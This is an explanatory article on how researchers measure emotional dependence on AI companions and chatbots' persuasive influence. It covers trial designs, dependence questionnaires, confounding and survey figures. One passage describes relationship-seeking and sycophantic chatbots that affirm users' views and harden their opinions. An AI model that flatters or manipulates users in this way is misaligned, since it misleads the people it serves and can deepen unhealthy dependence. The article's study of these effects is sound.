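# How researchers measure emotional dependence on AI companions and their power to persuade

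## AI companions, dependence and persuasion: the terms and the study designs

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for company, emotional support or a personal relationship. Some companies sell chatbots for that purpose. Replika offers a friend or partner with an optional avatar, and Character.AI lets people talk to fictional characters. People also confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which they may have opened for another task, such as rewriting an email. Psychologists, computer scientists and some of the AI companies study how this affects users. Much of their work stems from the worry that people come to need the chatbot and that a chatbot they trust can change what they think and do.

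Researchers define AI companions differently. *Playing Games with My Heart*, a 2026 evaluation of five companion apps, covers only products marketed as companions. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of 58 sources by Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), also includes systems that people use as a friend, confidant or coach, however they are marketed. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) distinguishes companions from assistants by their relational purpose, because the two increasingly run on the same underlying software.

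Defining companions by use rather than by design fits better with where the conversations happen. Among UK adults who had turned to AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, only 5% had used a product designed for it. Most had used a general assistant. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, put the share at 68%, while the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts it at 58%, although it describes a survey of the same size with the same headline results. In the United States, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 83% of companion users had recently used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI. However, its definition of companion users was loose enough to include people who used a language model for amusement,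 and its product figures cover use for any purpose. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, reports that many users of general tools start using them for social and emotional support within a few days, often without meaning to.

### Three outcomes that public debate runs together

When people ask whether AI companions are "bad for you", they may mean any of three things, and researchers measure them separately.

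Some studies measure loneliness, or well-being more broadly. Loneliness is the feeling of being isolated, however many people someone sees, so a person can feel less lonely while seeing fewer people. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, therefore measured it separately from socialisation, meaning contact with family and friends. Well-being also includes mood, anxiety, depression and satisfaction with life, which do not necessarily change together.

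*Emotional dependence* means needing the chatbot to manage one's feelings and being distressed when it is unavailable. *Problematic use* means use that is hard to control and harms other parts of life. A person can have either without the other. Someone who stays up role-playing until 3 a.m. and misses work has problematic use but may have no emotional need for the chatbot, while someone who talks to it for only ten minutes a day but cannot calm down without it is emotionally dependent without problematic use. Researchers measure both with questionnaires, which they supplement with observed behaviour.

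A narrower sign is *separation distress*, the sadness or upset people feel when conversations end or they lose access. It comes from attachment theory, the psychology of close bonds. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) lists it with two other marks of attachment: a "safe haven" to turn to in distress, and a "secure base" that gives a person the confidence to go out and do things. All three also occur in good human relationships, so separation distress alone does not establish harm. Kirk and colleagues add a distinction from addiction research between liking an experience and wanting more of it. People can keep wanting conversations they enjoy less and less, which a satisfaction rating would miss.

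The remaining outcome is influence, measured as the *persuasion effect*, which is the change in a person's attitude or behaviour that talking to the chatbot causes, compared with a control group. In the UK AI Security Institute's persuasion studies, for instance, people gave their views on political issues before and after a conversation with a model. Persuasion doesn't require attachment, and a user can be deeply attached to a chatbot that never tries to change their mind. But the researchers Lindahl interviewed suspect that growing attachment may leave people more open to harmful suggestions. Testing this requires separate measures of attachment and influence.

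Two chatbot behaviours come up under all three headings. *Relationship-seeking* means building a personal bond with the user, such as by showing feelings, disclosing things about itself or expressing investment in the user. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to affirm the user's views and choices. A sycophantic chatbot may influence someone by hardening an opinion they already held, and a study that looks only for changes of mind would miss this.

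One respondent's answer in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users that shares its title with the Elon survey, shows how a chatbot's effects on loneliness and dependence can differ. The respondent said chatbots gave them "immediate gratification" when lonely, but added, "I get so attached that I spend hours talking to them." This person might well get a good score on a loneliness question asked straight after a chat and a bad one on a dependence questionnaire. Neither measure would show whether the chatbot had changed the person's mind about anything.

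### What it takes to show an effect

Suppose a man called Owen separates from his wife in November and starts talking to ChatGPT every night. By February he is less lonely. We can't tell from this alone whether the chatbot helped, because he might have become less lonely without it.

The question is still too vague to answer. Researchers first have to fix the *estimand*, the exact quantity they want to estimate: which effect, of what, compared with what, in whom, over what time. "The effect of chatbots on loneliness" leaves nearly all of that open. A usable version would be the average effect, on the loneliness of recently separated adults, of three months of nightly chats compared with carrying on as before. Write Y(1) for Owen's loneliness in February with the chats, and Y(0) for his loneliness in that same February without them. The effect on Owen is

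Y(1) − Y(0).

Only one of these two Februaries happens, so nobody can calculate the effect for Owen. Researchers can estimate the average effect over many people, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], but they need other people's outcomes to substitute for the ones they can't observe.

Finding suitable people is hard. Nightly users will probably be lonelier than people who never use chatbots, because events like Owen's separation make people lonely and also send them to the chatbot. The separation is a *confounder*, something that affects both chatbot use and the outcome, and so creates or hides a link between them. Loneliness may also be a cause of the chatbot use rather than an effect of it. Comparing Owen with his own past has a different flaw. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would have recovered somewhat by February anyway. So even if the chatbot does nothing, comparing users with non-users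 tends to make it look harmful, and comparing users with their own past tends to make it look helpful.

*Randomisation* deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the chatbot. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, including in ways nobody thought to measure. The people who do not get the treatment under study form the *control group*, and they answer the same questions on the same dates. A randomised trial can still lack the control group that a particular question needs. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to nine combinations of chatbot type and conversation topic, but everyone used a chatbot. As they point out, holidays or the season could therefore explain any change that all the groups shared.

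Participants do not always follow their random assignment. Some in the chatbot group will hardly open it, and some controls will use one anyway. The standard remedy is an *intention-to-treat* analysis, which compares people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they complied. Comparing heavy with light users is less reliable because minutes of use are a *post-treatment variable*, which researchers measure after random assignment and which the assignment may have changed. Fang and colleagues asked everyone for at least five minutes a day, and average use ranged from about one minute to nearly 28. Someone who talks for 28 minutes may be having a terrible month, and random assignment does not balance such differences between heavy and light users.

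Researchers usually report results as a *standardised effect*, written d or β, which expresses a difference in standard deviations of the outcome (the standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread). Many authors also use β for regression coefficients in ordinary scale points, so a β is not always standardised. At the start of Fang and colleagues' trial, loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4 averaged 2.22, with a standard deviation of 0.77. An effect of 0.1 would be a shift of about 0.08 points on that scale. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the less lonely group would then be less lonely than a random member of the other group about 53 times in 100. The same average could come from one person in ten shifting by a whole standard deviation while everyone else stays the same, and Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being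 on ChatGPT*, warn that effects on a small group of users may not show up in averages.

People's answers can bias even a well-randomised trial, because participants know whether they got the chatbot. If Owen joins a study of "AI and loneliness", he may guess what the researchers hope to find and report slightly less loneliness to be helpful. This is a *demand effect*. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* reviews the work of the psychologist Martin Orne, who noticed how eager participants were to play the "good subject". Some participants do the opposite. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which people resisted a hypothesis they disliked.

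*Ecological validity* is how closely the people, chatbot and setting of a study resemble real use. Owen talks to ChatGPT at midnight because he wants to, about whatever is on his mind, whereas a paid participant may have to discuss a set topic with a chatbot whose voice the researchers chose. Phang and colleagues list these constraints among the limits of their trial and expect that they reduced emotional use.

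*Attrition* is when participants drop out of a study. It biases a trial when the groups lose different numbers or kinds of people. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), a study with repeated sessions, people who were less engaged with the study's chatbot were more likely to withdraw. When that happens, average attachment can rise from session to session even if no one becomes more attached.

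### The families of design

The main designs differ in who decides who uses the chatbot, and that largely settles how much confounding they have to deal with.

| Design | Who decides who uses the chatbot | Usual length | What researchers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | Users | One questionnaire | Users' own account of their use and feelings |
| Repeated survey | Users | Weeks to years | The same people's answers on two or more dates |
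| Usage logs | Users | Weeks to months | Messages, minutes, automated labels of content |
| Before-and-after comparison without randomisation | Users, or an event such as an outage | Days to years | Posts or logs before and after, often beside those of similar people |
| Single-session experiment | Researchers, at random | Minutes, sometimes with a later follow-up | Mood, loneliness or distress |
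| Assigned-use trial against another activity | Researchers, at random | Weeks | Repeated questionnaires, chat records |
| Assigned-use trial of different chatbot versions | Everyone uses one; researchers pick the version at random | Weeks | Repeated questionnaires, chat records |
| Deactivation trial | Existing users; researchers pick at random who stops | Weeks | Questionnaires, daily diaries, checks on compliance |
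| Test on a live service | Users; the company picks at random who gets which version | Days to months | Logs, sometimes a short survey |
| Persuasion experiment | Researchers, at random | Often one conversation | Attitudes or behaviour |

An *assigned-use trial* is a randomised trial in which researchers tell people to use a chatbot for a set time. In a *deactivation trial*, they pay existing users to stop for a while.

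Some studies without randomisation try to approximate it. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used posts on the forum site Reddit, matched companion users to similar people, and subtracted the comparison group's change over time from the users' change. This removes the effects of differences that stay constant and trends that both groups share. It would not remove the effect of Owen's separation if that happened in the same month as his first chat and nobody in the comparison group went through one. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) related people's chatbot use on one date to their well-being on a later date, and adjusted for their well-being at the start.

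A short experiment can isolate an effect more clearly. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), participants either had one chatbot session or only filled in the questionnaires, and the main outcome was their distress seven days later. Such a trial can test the effect of one conversation, but not of a nightly habit like Owen's.

The choice of design depends on the question, and questions that sound alike can need different comparisons. To test whether using a chatbot makes people lonelier, researchers need to compare people who start using one with similar people who do not. What the second group does instead also matters. An evening spent chatting with a bot may look better than an evening alone but worse than a phone call to a friend. Li and colleagues similarly note that researchers can't show that chatbots displace human company without knowing how much of it people would otherwise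 have had.

To test whether a chatbot feature makes people dependent, researchers need to compare groups that all use chatbots but differ in that feature. Kirk and colleagues had people talk for four weeks to one of five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. Any difference between the groups then comes from the version. However, if all five versions increased dependence by the same amount, comparing them would not reveal the increase. This kind of evidence can support a rule about one feature, but a rule about access to chatbots altogether requires comparison with a group that has no chatbot.

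Whether people would be better off without AI is a question about existing users. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, argue that trials which introduce people to AI can only measure its effects on new adopters, and that people who have never used it are becoming harder to find. They randomly assigned regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. They chose one day for the comparison group so that both groups would give something up, which should limit demand effects and uneven dropout. Dropout was still uneven, with 86% of the two-week group completing the final survey of the trial period, compared with 74% of the one-day group.

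The effect of stopping is not necessarily the opposite of the effect of starting. If Owen has let his friendships lapse during a year of nightly chats with ChatGPT, two weeks without it will not necessarily bring them back, and he may miss it during that time.

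## How dependence is measured: questionnaires and behaviour

Most studies measure dependence on a chatbot by having people rate statements about themselves. Fang and colleagues used four questionnaires, and other researchers use the same ones or shortened versions of them. Two cover a person's life in general and are older than today's chatbots, while the other two are about the chatbot.

| Questionnaire | Outcome | Sample item | Scoring | Origin |
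|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULS-8 | Loneliness | "I lack companionship" | 8 items, 1 (never) to 4 (often) | 1987 short form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale |
| LSNS-6 | Social contact | Number of friends the person could call on for help | 6 items, 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more) | Lubben Social Network Scale, made for older adults living at home |
| ADS-9, "craving" items only | Emotional dependence | "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot" | 5 items, 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) | 2022 Affective Dependence Scale, about dependence on other people |
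| PCUS | Problematic use | "I progressively spend more time on the chatbot" | 11 items, 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) | 2024 Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, modelled on criteria for gaming disorder |

Researchers reverse the scores of items worded in the opposite direction, such as "I am an outgoing person" in the ULS-8, then average each person's answers to get their overall score.

The LSNS-6 is a crude way to detect a change in someone's social life. In Fang and colleagues' version, only two of the six questions are about contact in the past week. The other four count the relatives and friends a person could confide in or call on for help, and those numbers would barely change in a month even if the person had stopped going out. The answer bands are also wide, so hearing from five friends in a week scores the same as hearing from eight. A trial could therefore find no change on this scale even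 if participants saw less of their friends and relatives.

The PCUS is closest to the everyday idea of addiction, with items on lost sleep, failed attempts to cut down and lying to family about use. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reports that the scale's developers tested it on 1,040 Taiwanese adults, and that scores rose with time spent on ChatGPT and with depression. The scoring is unclear, because Vasiliu describes four answer options but gives a range of totals from 11 to 55, which would require five options for each of the eleven items.

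One of the eleven PCUS items is about feeling anxious or irritable without access to the chatbot, and another is about turning to it to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Together they come close to the definition of emotional dependence. An emotionally dependent person will therefore score somewhat higher on the PCUS even if nothing else in their life has suffered, although studies report dependence and problematic use as separate outcomes. The second item also makes PCUS scores correlate with anxiety, because people who are rarely anxious have less reason to use a chatbot this way.

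### What rewording loses

To measure emotional dependence, Fang and colleagues took questionnaire items about a loved person and replaced the person with "the chatbot". One reworded item is "When the chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness." Human partners can distance themselves, and *I Can't Do without You*, a review of treatments for affective dependence, describes people who fear abandonment and often choose partners who are rejecting, elusive or unattainable. A chatbot answers at any hour and does not leave for someone else, so respondents have to decide for themselves what "distances itself" could mean, perhaps an outage, a refusal or a colder tone after an update. Someone who can't think of an example may well disagree with the statement, however attached they are.

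Other items lose their emotional content when applied to a chatbot. "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available" would suggest a worrying dependence if said about a girlfriend, but a programmer with a deadline could agree with it about ChatGPT. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* raises the concern that several dependence measures researchers devised for their own studies may not distinguish emotional dependence from relying on a tool to get things done. This might explain an odd result in Fang and colleagues' trial, where time spent with the chatbot was more strongly associated with emotional dependence among people assigned impersonal topics, such as budgeting, than among people who chose their own. The researchers suggest that heavy users in the impersonal-topic group may have relied on the chatbot for decisions rather than comfort.

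More careful rewording helps up to a point. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* adapted the same kind of craving items for adolescents. The researchers revised items that still sounded romantic, had five experts rate every item, and tried out the questionnaire before the survey. The experts' relevance ratings averaged 0.96 out of 1. This is evidence that the items make sense to psychologists, but it can't establish that adolescents with high scores would struggle without the chatbot.

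Scales from gambling and gaming research have a different weakness. The item "I progressively spend more time on the chatbot" is meant to measure *tolerance*, an addict's need for more of something to get the same effect, but it also describes a new user who is still discovering what ChatGPT can do. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of "problematic AI use" and found scales taken from research on social media, smartphones and computers. One study had borrowed seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. The reviewers object that using such criteria presupposes that chatbot use works like gambling or gaming, an assumption researchers ought to test.

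They also compared what each study set out to measure with what its items asked about. Six studies defined the problem as psychological or emotional dependence. Four of these measured it with items about addiction or compulsive use, and only one used items mainly about emotional dependence.

### Six indicators in one score

Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, surveyed 666 adults in China, whom they recruited through online communities of companion users. Their outcome is the average of six statements, which people rated from 1 to 7. In substance, the statements are:

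- I have tried to cut down and failed.
- I get irritable or anxious when I can't use my companion.
- I know too much of it is bad for me, but I still find my use hard to control.
- My companion "really understands me as a person".
- I am specially attached to it and increasingly need it to stay emotionally stable.
- I sometimes put it ahead of talking to real people.

Only the third statement refers to harm, and respondents judge that harm for themselves. The first comes close, since someone who has tried and failed to cut down is not living as they want to. The second describes separation distress, which people also feel in good relationships. Relying on the companion for emotional stability is more a risk than a harm, and how large a risk depends on what else the person could turn to and what the company does with the product. Putting the companion first "sometimes" isn't necessarily harmful,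 since it could mean missing a friend's birthday or ignoring a call from an abusive ex-husband.

Feeling understood is not a harm, but in one study it counts towards classifying people as "problematic". Kirk and colleagues instead considered it one of the more positive aspects of a deepening relationship, and treated its decline over four weeks as a bad sign.

Liu and colleagues do have a statistical case for a single score. Respondents who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, and when the researchers modelled the first three statements (behaviour) and the last three (relationship) as separate factors, the two correlated at 0.9998. Loss of control and feeling understood may really go together among people who join companion forums. But agreeing with any of the statements counts as more dependence, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read would produce the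 same pattern.

Even a real correlation would not make the six statements interchangeable. Suppose one woman rates the first three at 6 and the last three at 2, while another does the reverse. Both average 4. The first woman can't stop using her companion, though she gets little from it. The second is fond of hers and relies on it, but can stop using it when she likes. A daily time limit might help the first woman but would probably only annoy the second.

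Liu and colleagues are cautious about what the score means. They renamed it from "pathological emotional dependency" to "problematic emotional dependence", and they state that their results do not show that companions replaced human relationships.

### Attachment, addiction or neither

Researchers also disagree about what they are measuring. Of the 37 studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, 16 treated problematic AI use as a behavioural addiction or compulsion, nine as over-reliance on AI for thinking and six as psychological or emotional dependence. Two studies fell into two of these groups, and eight others gave no definition. According to one study, the field now recognises AI dependency as a behavioural addiction, but according to another from the same year, dependence is generally less severe than addiction. Neither the DSM-5-TR nor the ICD-11, the main diagnostic manuals, lists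 a disorder of chatbot use, although both include gambling disorder and the ICD-11 also includes gaming disorder.

The argument that people can become addicted to AI companions rests on similarities between their reactions and those seen in addiction. After Replika removed its erotic role-play, users wrote of grief, anger and distress, which Vasiliu compares to withdrawal. Attachment theory instead treats these as the feelings people have when they lose anyone they are close to. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of how people react when a companion is altered or lost, explains the bond mainly through attachment theory and finds that the evidence does not establish a clinical disorder.

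Attachment and addiction both predict distress when someone loses a chatbot, so it is easier to tell them apart by how people behave while the chatbot is available. If it works as a secure base, people should go out and do more because they have it. If they are addicted, using it should crowd out the rest of their lives even when they want to cut down.

Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, separates what people use AI for from how well they control their use. Someone can rely on a chatbot for drafting or comfort, often and with strong feelings, and still be in control. Yan reserves the word "dependence" for impaired control or harm to daily life, a stricter definition than most of the scales use, and agrees with critics of the term "AI addiction" that heavy use shouldn't be medicalised without evidence of impairment.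 The evidence for all of these positions is thin. Yan rated 16 of the 22 empirical studies in the synthesis as weak evidence about cause and effect and the other six as moderate. Yan made these judgements alone and did not keep full search records.

Whether dependence is labelled an addiction could matter for treatment. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who had created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on the same idol. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. A strict addiction model would point towards stopping. Instead, with his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two sisterly characters and left out romantic themes, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. This was only one patient, followed very briefly, but the romantic form of the bond seems to have been more of a problem than the bond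 itself.

Researchers who use dependence scales can reply that they don't need the scores to diagnose anyone. Liu and colleagues present their scale as a continuous measure with no clinical threshold. Vasiliu argues for a spectrum from adaptive to problematic use, which would let clinicians look out for distress, impairment and loss of control without waiting for a disorder to be officially recognised. This reply is good enough for a trial of whether a warmer chatbot increases dependence, because researchers only need to find that the average score rises more in the group using that chatbot than in the other group, whether or not anyone is ill.

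That reply doesn't cover estimates of how many people are dependent. Vasiliu cites a study of Chinese adolescents that classed 17% as dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later. Such percentages require a cut-off, and unless there is evidence that people above it fare worse than people just below it, researchers could just as well have chosen another and reported a very different percentage.

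### Floor effects, short scales and wording

After the first week of Fang and colleagues' trial, emotional dependence averaged 1.45 and problematic use 1.20, on scales where the lowest possible score is 1. The problematic use average equals a total of about 13 points on the PCUS, where the minimum is 11. This is a *floor effect*, meaning that so many people score at or near the minimum that the scale can't register improvement in them or distinguish those with no dependence from those with a little. An average of 1.45 could arise if 70% of people disagreed with every statement and the other 30% averaged 2.5. A safer chatbot that reduced the 30% group's average to 2 would lower the overall average by only 0.15.

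People can't rate their dependence on a chatbot they have not yet used, so the researchers took their first reading after a week with the assigned version and adjusted the final scores for it. But because that reading came after treatment had begun, the adjustment removes part of any difference that the versions made in the first week.

Strong wording pushes scores towards the bottom of the scale, because few people will agree after a week that losing ChatGPT would be more than they could bear. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress by how sad people felt when conversations ended, and the average was in the 40s on a scale from 0 to 100. The trials also differed in country and chatbot, so the scores are not directly comparable, but it is much easier to admit to some sadness than to an unbearable emptiness. A journalist could use the sadness question to report that people were moderately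 upset to part from a chatbot, or the emptiness question to report that hardly anyone was dependent.

The number of questions also matters. Phang and colleagues surveyed ChatGPT users through a pop-up with 11 multiple-choice questions, most of which were the only question on their topic. Short questionnaires suit people who opened ChatGPT to do something else, and 4,076 responded. Single questions can work tolerably well. According to *Problem mobile gaming*, yes/no questions about whether someone has a gaming problem correlate meaningfully with standardised scales.

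The price is noise. If ρ is the reliability of one question, meaning the share of variation in the answers that reflects real differences between people, then the average of k similar questions has a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Liu and colleagues' six-item score has a reliability of 0.91, which implies about 0.64 for a single item. Measurement noise reduces a standardised effect to its true size multiplied by the square root of the reliability. A true effect of 0.5 would therefore appear as about 0.48 with all six items and 0.40 with one, and a trial using the single item would need over 40% more participants to detect it equally well. Extra questions average out the noise, but they don't help if the score combines things that should be measured separately.

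Whether researchers measure use or emotional dependence can affect whether AI companions appear to help or harm lonely people. For *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou. Those who used AI for companionship scored 1.2 points lower on a short loneliness scale than those who did not, after adjustment for health, household and other circumstances. Among the users, though, each additional point of emotional dependence was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness. These findings are compatible, and both are correlations at a single point in time.

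### The goodbye test and other behaviour

Questionnaires also depend on people knowing and admitting how attached they are. Phang and colleagues warn that survey answers may reflect how users see themselves more than what they do, so they paired their survey with automated labelling of conversations. Kirk and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, added a small behavioural test at the end of their study, in which participants could spend some time saying goodbye to the AI or leave.

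Overall, 44% said goodbye. They reported more separation distress than those who left without doing so (65.6 against 35.9). This gives the questionnaire some support, because people who reported more distress were also more willing to give up time.

People may instead say goodbye out of politeness. They say "please" and "thank you" to chatbots, and Kirk and colleagues cite older research in which people were as polite to computers as they would be to a person. The researchers therefore compared people who had talked to the AI for a month with a separate group who had talked to it once. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month. Odds are not the same as probabilities, so if 44% is the rate after a month, doubled odds imply a rate of roughly 28% after a single session. Well over half of the month-long rate could therefore be due to politeness, or to whatever else makes people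 say goodbye after a single conversation. The researchers also did not randomise people between the two groups, so those who signed up for a month of daily sessions may have been more conscientious, or fonder of chatbots, from the start.

The randomised comparison between warm and cold versions is harder to interpret. On average, there was no clear difference in goodbyes between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. Moderately warm versions had the highest rate, but the coldest version also had a raised rate. This would be surprising if goodbyes measured only attachment, because participants reported less attachment to cold versions in the questionnaires. Nearly 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Perhaps some people wanted a friendlier ending than the formal one the coldest version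 gave them.

The chatbot's warmth affected goodbyes after a month but not after a single session. This counts against politeness alone as the explanation, because people who were only being polite should not need a month to respond to warmth. The gap in reported sadness is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who treats a chatbot as a person is likely both to say goodbye and to report being sad. A better test would make saying goodbye take much longer, since few people would spend twenty minutes just to be polite.

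Other behaviour would capture other parts of dependence. Returning after a break can reflect habit or wanting, but people also return because the AI is useful, for example to finish a spreadsheet. A log of visits can't separate habit or wanting from usefulness unless it also records what people came back for.

An outage is a closer test of separation distress, because people lose access without choosing to. But these people are hard to observe. Those who post about the outage online are probably the most upset, and some are angry about losing a feature they paid for.

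Researchers could also find the smallest payment for which someone would give up the product for a month. On its own, this is a poor measure of dependence because it reflects everything the person gets from the product. A freelancer might demand $300 because ChatGPT writes her invoices, while a lonely man who wishes he could stop might accept $20. A better way to measure impaired control would be to have users set their own daily limit and check the logs to see whether they keep to it.

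## Surveys of users, taken once or repeated

By surveying a representative sample, researchers can estimate how many people in a country use AI for company, including people who would never join a trial. In May 2026, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 4,268 American adult internet users for Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center and weighted their answers to match the population. By the centre's definition, 27% had used AI as a companion in the previous six months.

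### How the definition moves the number

The centre counted anyone who had used a language model for at least one of seven purposes: companionship when lonely, romantic chat, role-play, discussing feelings, sharing experiences, advice on personal matters, or amusement. Of those who qualified, 66% had used one for amusement, the most common purpose, and only 20% had turned to AI when lonely, or about 5% of adult internet users. If the centre had left out amusement, its figure would have been between 10% and 27%, since at least the 38% who had asked for personal advice would still have qualified. A narrower question gives a lower figure, as in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), which reports that one in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support.

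Results from surveys of teenagers differ even more. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once. A few months later, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) reported in *How Teens Use and View AI* that 16% of the same age group had ever used a chatbot for casual conversation, and 12% for emotional support or advice.

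Most of these teenagers are very unlikely to have stopped using companions by the autumn. Common Sense Media had defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), this definition also covered general tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, so a teenager who had only asked ChatGPT about homework might have answered yes. Michael Robb, who co-wrote the survey, told Education Week (2025) that he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with general tools, though he thought the true number was probably still large. When the survey asked about purposes, the share fell to about a third, which still included practising conversations. Because both figures come from real surveys, a campaigner could quote 72% and a chatbot company 12%.

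Surveys are much less useful for explaining why users differ from non-users. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Of those who used AI daily for any purpose, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. The report offers two explanations, either of which would produce these percentages: lonely children may go to AI for support, or relying on AI may displace healthier ways of coping.

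### A one-off survey of Character.AI users

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, reports the most detailed one-off survey of companion users. The researchers recruited 1,131 American adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. All had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. For a $20 bonus, 237 of them also shared chat histories totaling 464,687 messages.

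The donated chats show that a single question about companionship can be unreliable. Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but 51% used words like "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their chatbot relationships, and 92.9% of the donors had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship. The donors were a select group, since they had to install a browser extension and could choose which chats to share. Role-play also complicates the count, because a user may play a character's husband for the story without wanting a companion.

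Participants rated their well-being on six items from 1 to 7, covering loneliness, mood, life satisfaction, support and belonging. Those who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower than other participants who used them equally intensely. The gap also appeared when the researchers identified companionship use from participants' descriptions or chats. But more intense use overall went with higher well-being. The intensity score includes an item about being proud to tell people about one's chatbots, so it may partly reflect confidence.

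The gap depended on *self-disclosure*, or how willing people were to tell the chatbot personal things. At an average level of disclosure, people who came mainly for companionship scored 0.28 points lower than others. Based on the study's coefficients, the gap would be about 0.66 points at one standard deviation above average and would disappear at one standard deviation below. This pattern is based on the roughly 133 people who chose companionship as their main reason. When Zhang and colleagues used the relationship descriptions instead, the pattern was weaker and not statistically significant.

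People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and they disclosed more. However, this use was associated with lower well-being to about the same degree in people with small and large networks. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), a news article from the researchers' own university, reports that intense use by people with small networks was associated with poor well-being. But the paper's coefficients show a link between intense use and well-being that was positive on average, and more positive for people with small networks than for those with large ones.

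### How loneliness alone can produce the correlation

The Character.AI chats in which people disclosed most were often about emotional distress (61%) or suicidal thoughts (18%). Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts was very probably unhappy before opening the app. Unhappiness would then be a cause of confiding in the chatbot rather than an effect of it, which is called *reverse causation*.

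An invented example shows how strong a correlation it can create. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 people are lonely, and 40% of the lonely people use a companion, compared with 10% of the others. Suppose also that using one has no effect on anyone's loneliness.

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a companion | 120 | 70 | 63% |
| Does not | 180 | 630 | 22% |

A survey of these people would show that users are nearly three times as likely to be lonely as non-users. The correlation between use and loneliness is 0.35, which most psychologists would take seriously. A larger sample would only make researchers more confident in the number.

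The same survey could make even a helpful product look harmful. Suppose the companion made one in four of its 120 lonely users no longer lonely, leaving 90. Then 47% of users would still be lonely, compared with 22% of non-users.

Confounders such as Owen's separation produce the same kind of pattern. Researchers can adjust for the ones they have measured, such as the number of close friends. When Zhang and colleagues included number of close friends in their model, the companionship gap was 0.22 points instead of 0.48. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the model with the smaller gap left out how intensely people used the chatbots. Even so, the gap clearly depends on what the researchers adjust for. They had no measure of a recent separation or a history of depression, and they say they can't rule out confounding or reverse causation.

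Surveying only current users also misses people who quit. About half of Zhang and colleagues' participants had used Character.AI for more than a year. Someone who deleted it after feeling better would not have qualified, and neither would someone who gave it up because it was making them miserable. The remaining users could therefore seem better or worse off than the full group of people who ever tried it.

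### Which came first: cross-lagged analysis

If researchers survey the same people again, they can check whether use or loneliness came first. The usual method is *cross-lagged analysis*. Suppose the surveys take place in April and August. The researchers fit two equations:

loneliness in August = a + b × loneliness in April + c × use in April

use in August = d + e × use in April + f × loneliness in April

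The terms b and e account for people's tendency to stay as they are. The terms c and f are the *cross-lagged paths*. To estimate c, the researchers in effect take people who were equally lonely in April and check whether the heavier chatbot users among them were lonelier by August. To estimate f, they in effect take people who used chatbots equally in April and check whether the lonelier ones used them more by August. If loneliness drives use and use has no effect on loneliness, f should be positive and c should be about zero.

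c can still mislead, because one answer in April is a rough guide to how lonely someone usually is. Suppose two women both answer 4 out of 7 in April, but one usually answers 6 and was having a good week. By August she will probably be back near 6. She is also more likely than the other woman to have been using a companion, because she is usually lonelier. Her return to her usual level will then be counted in c as an effect of the companion.

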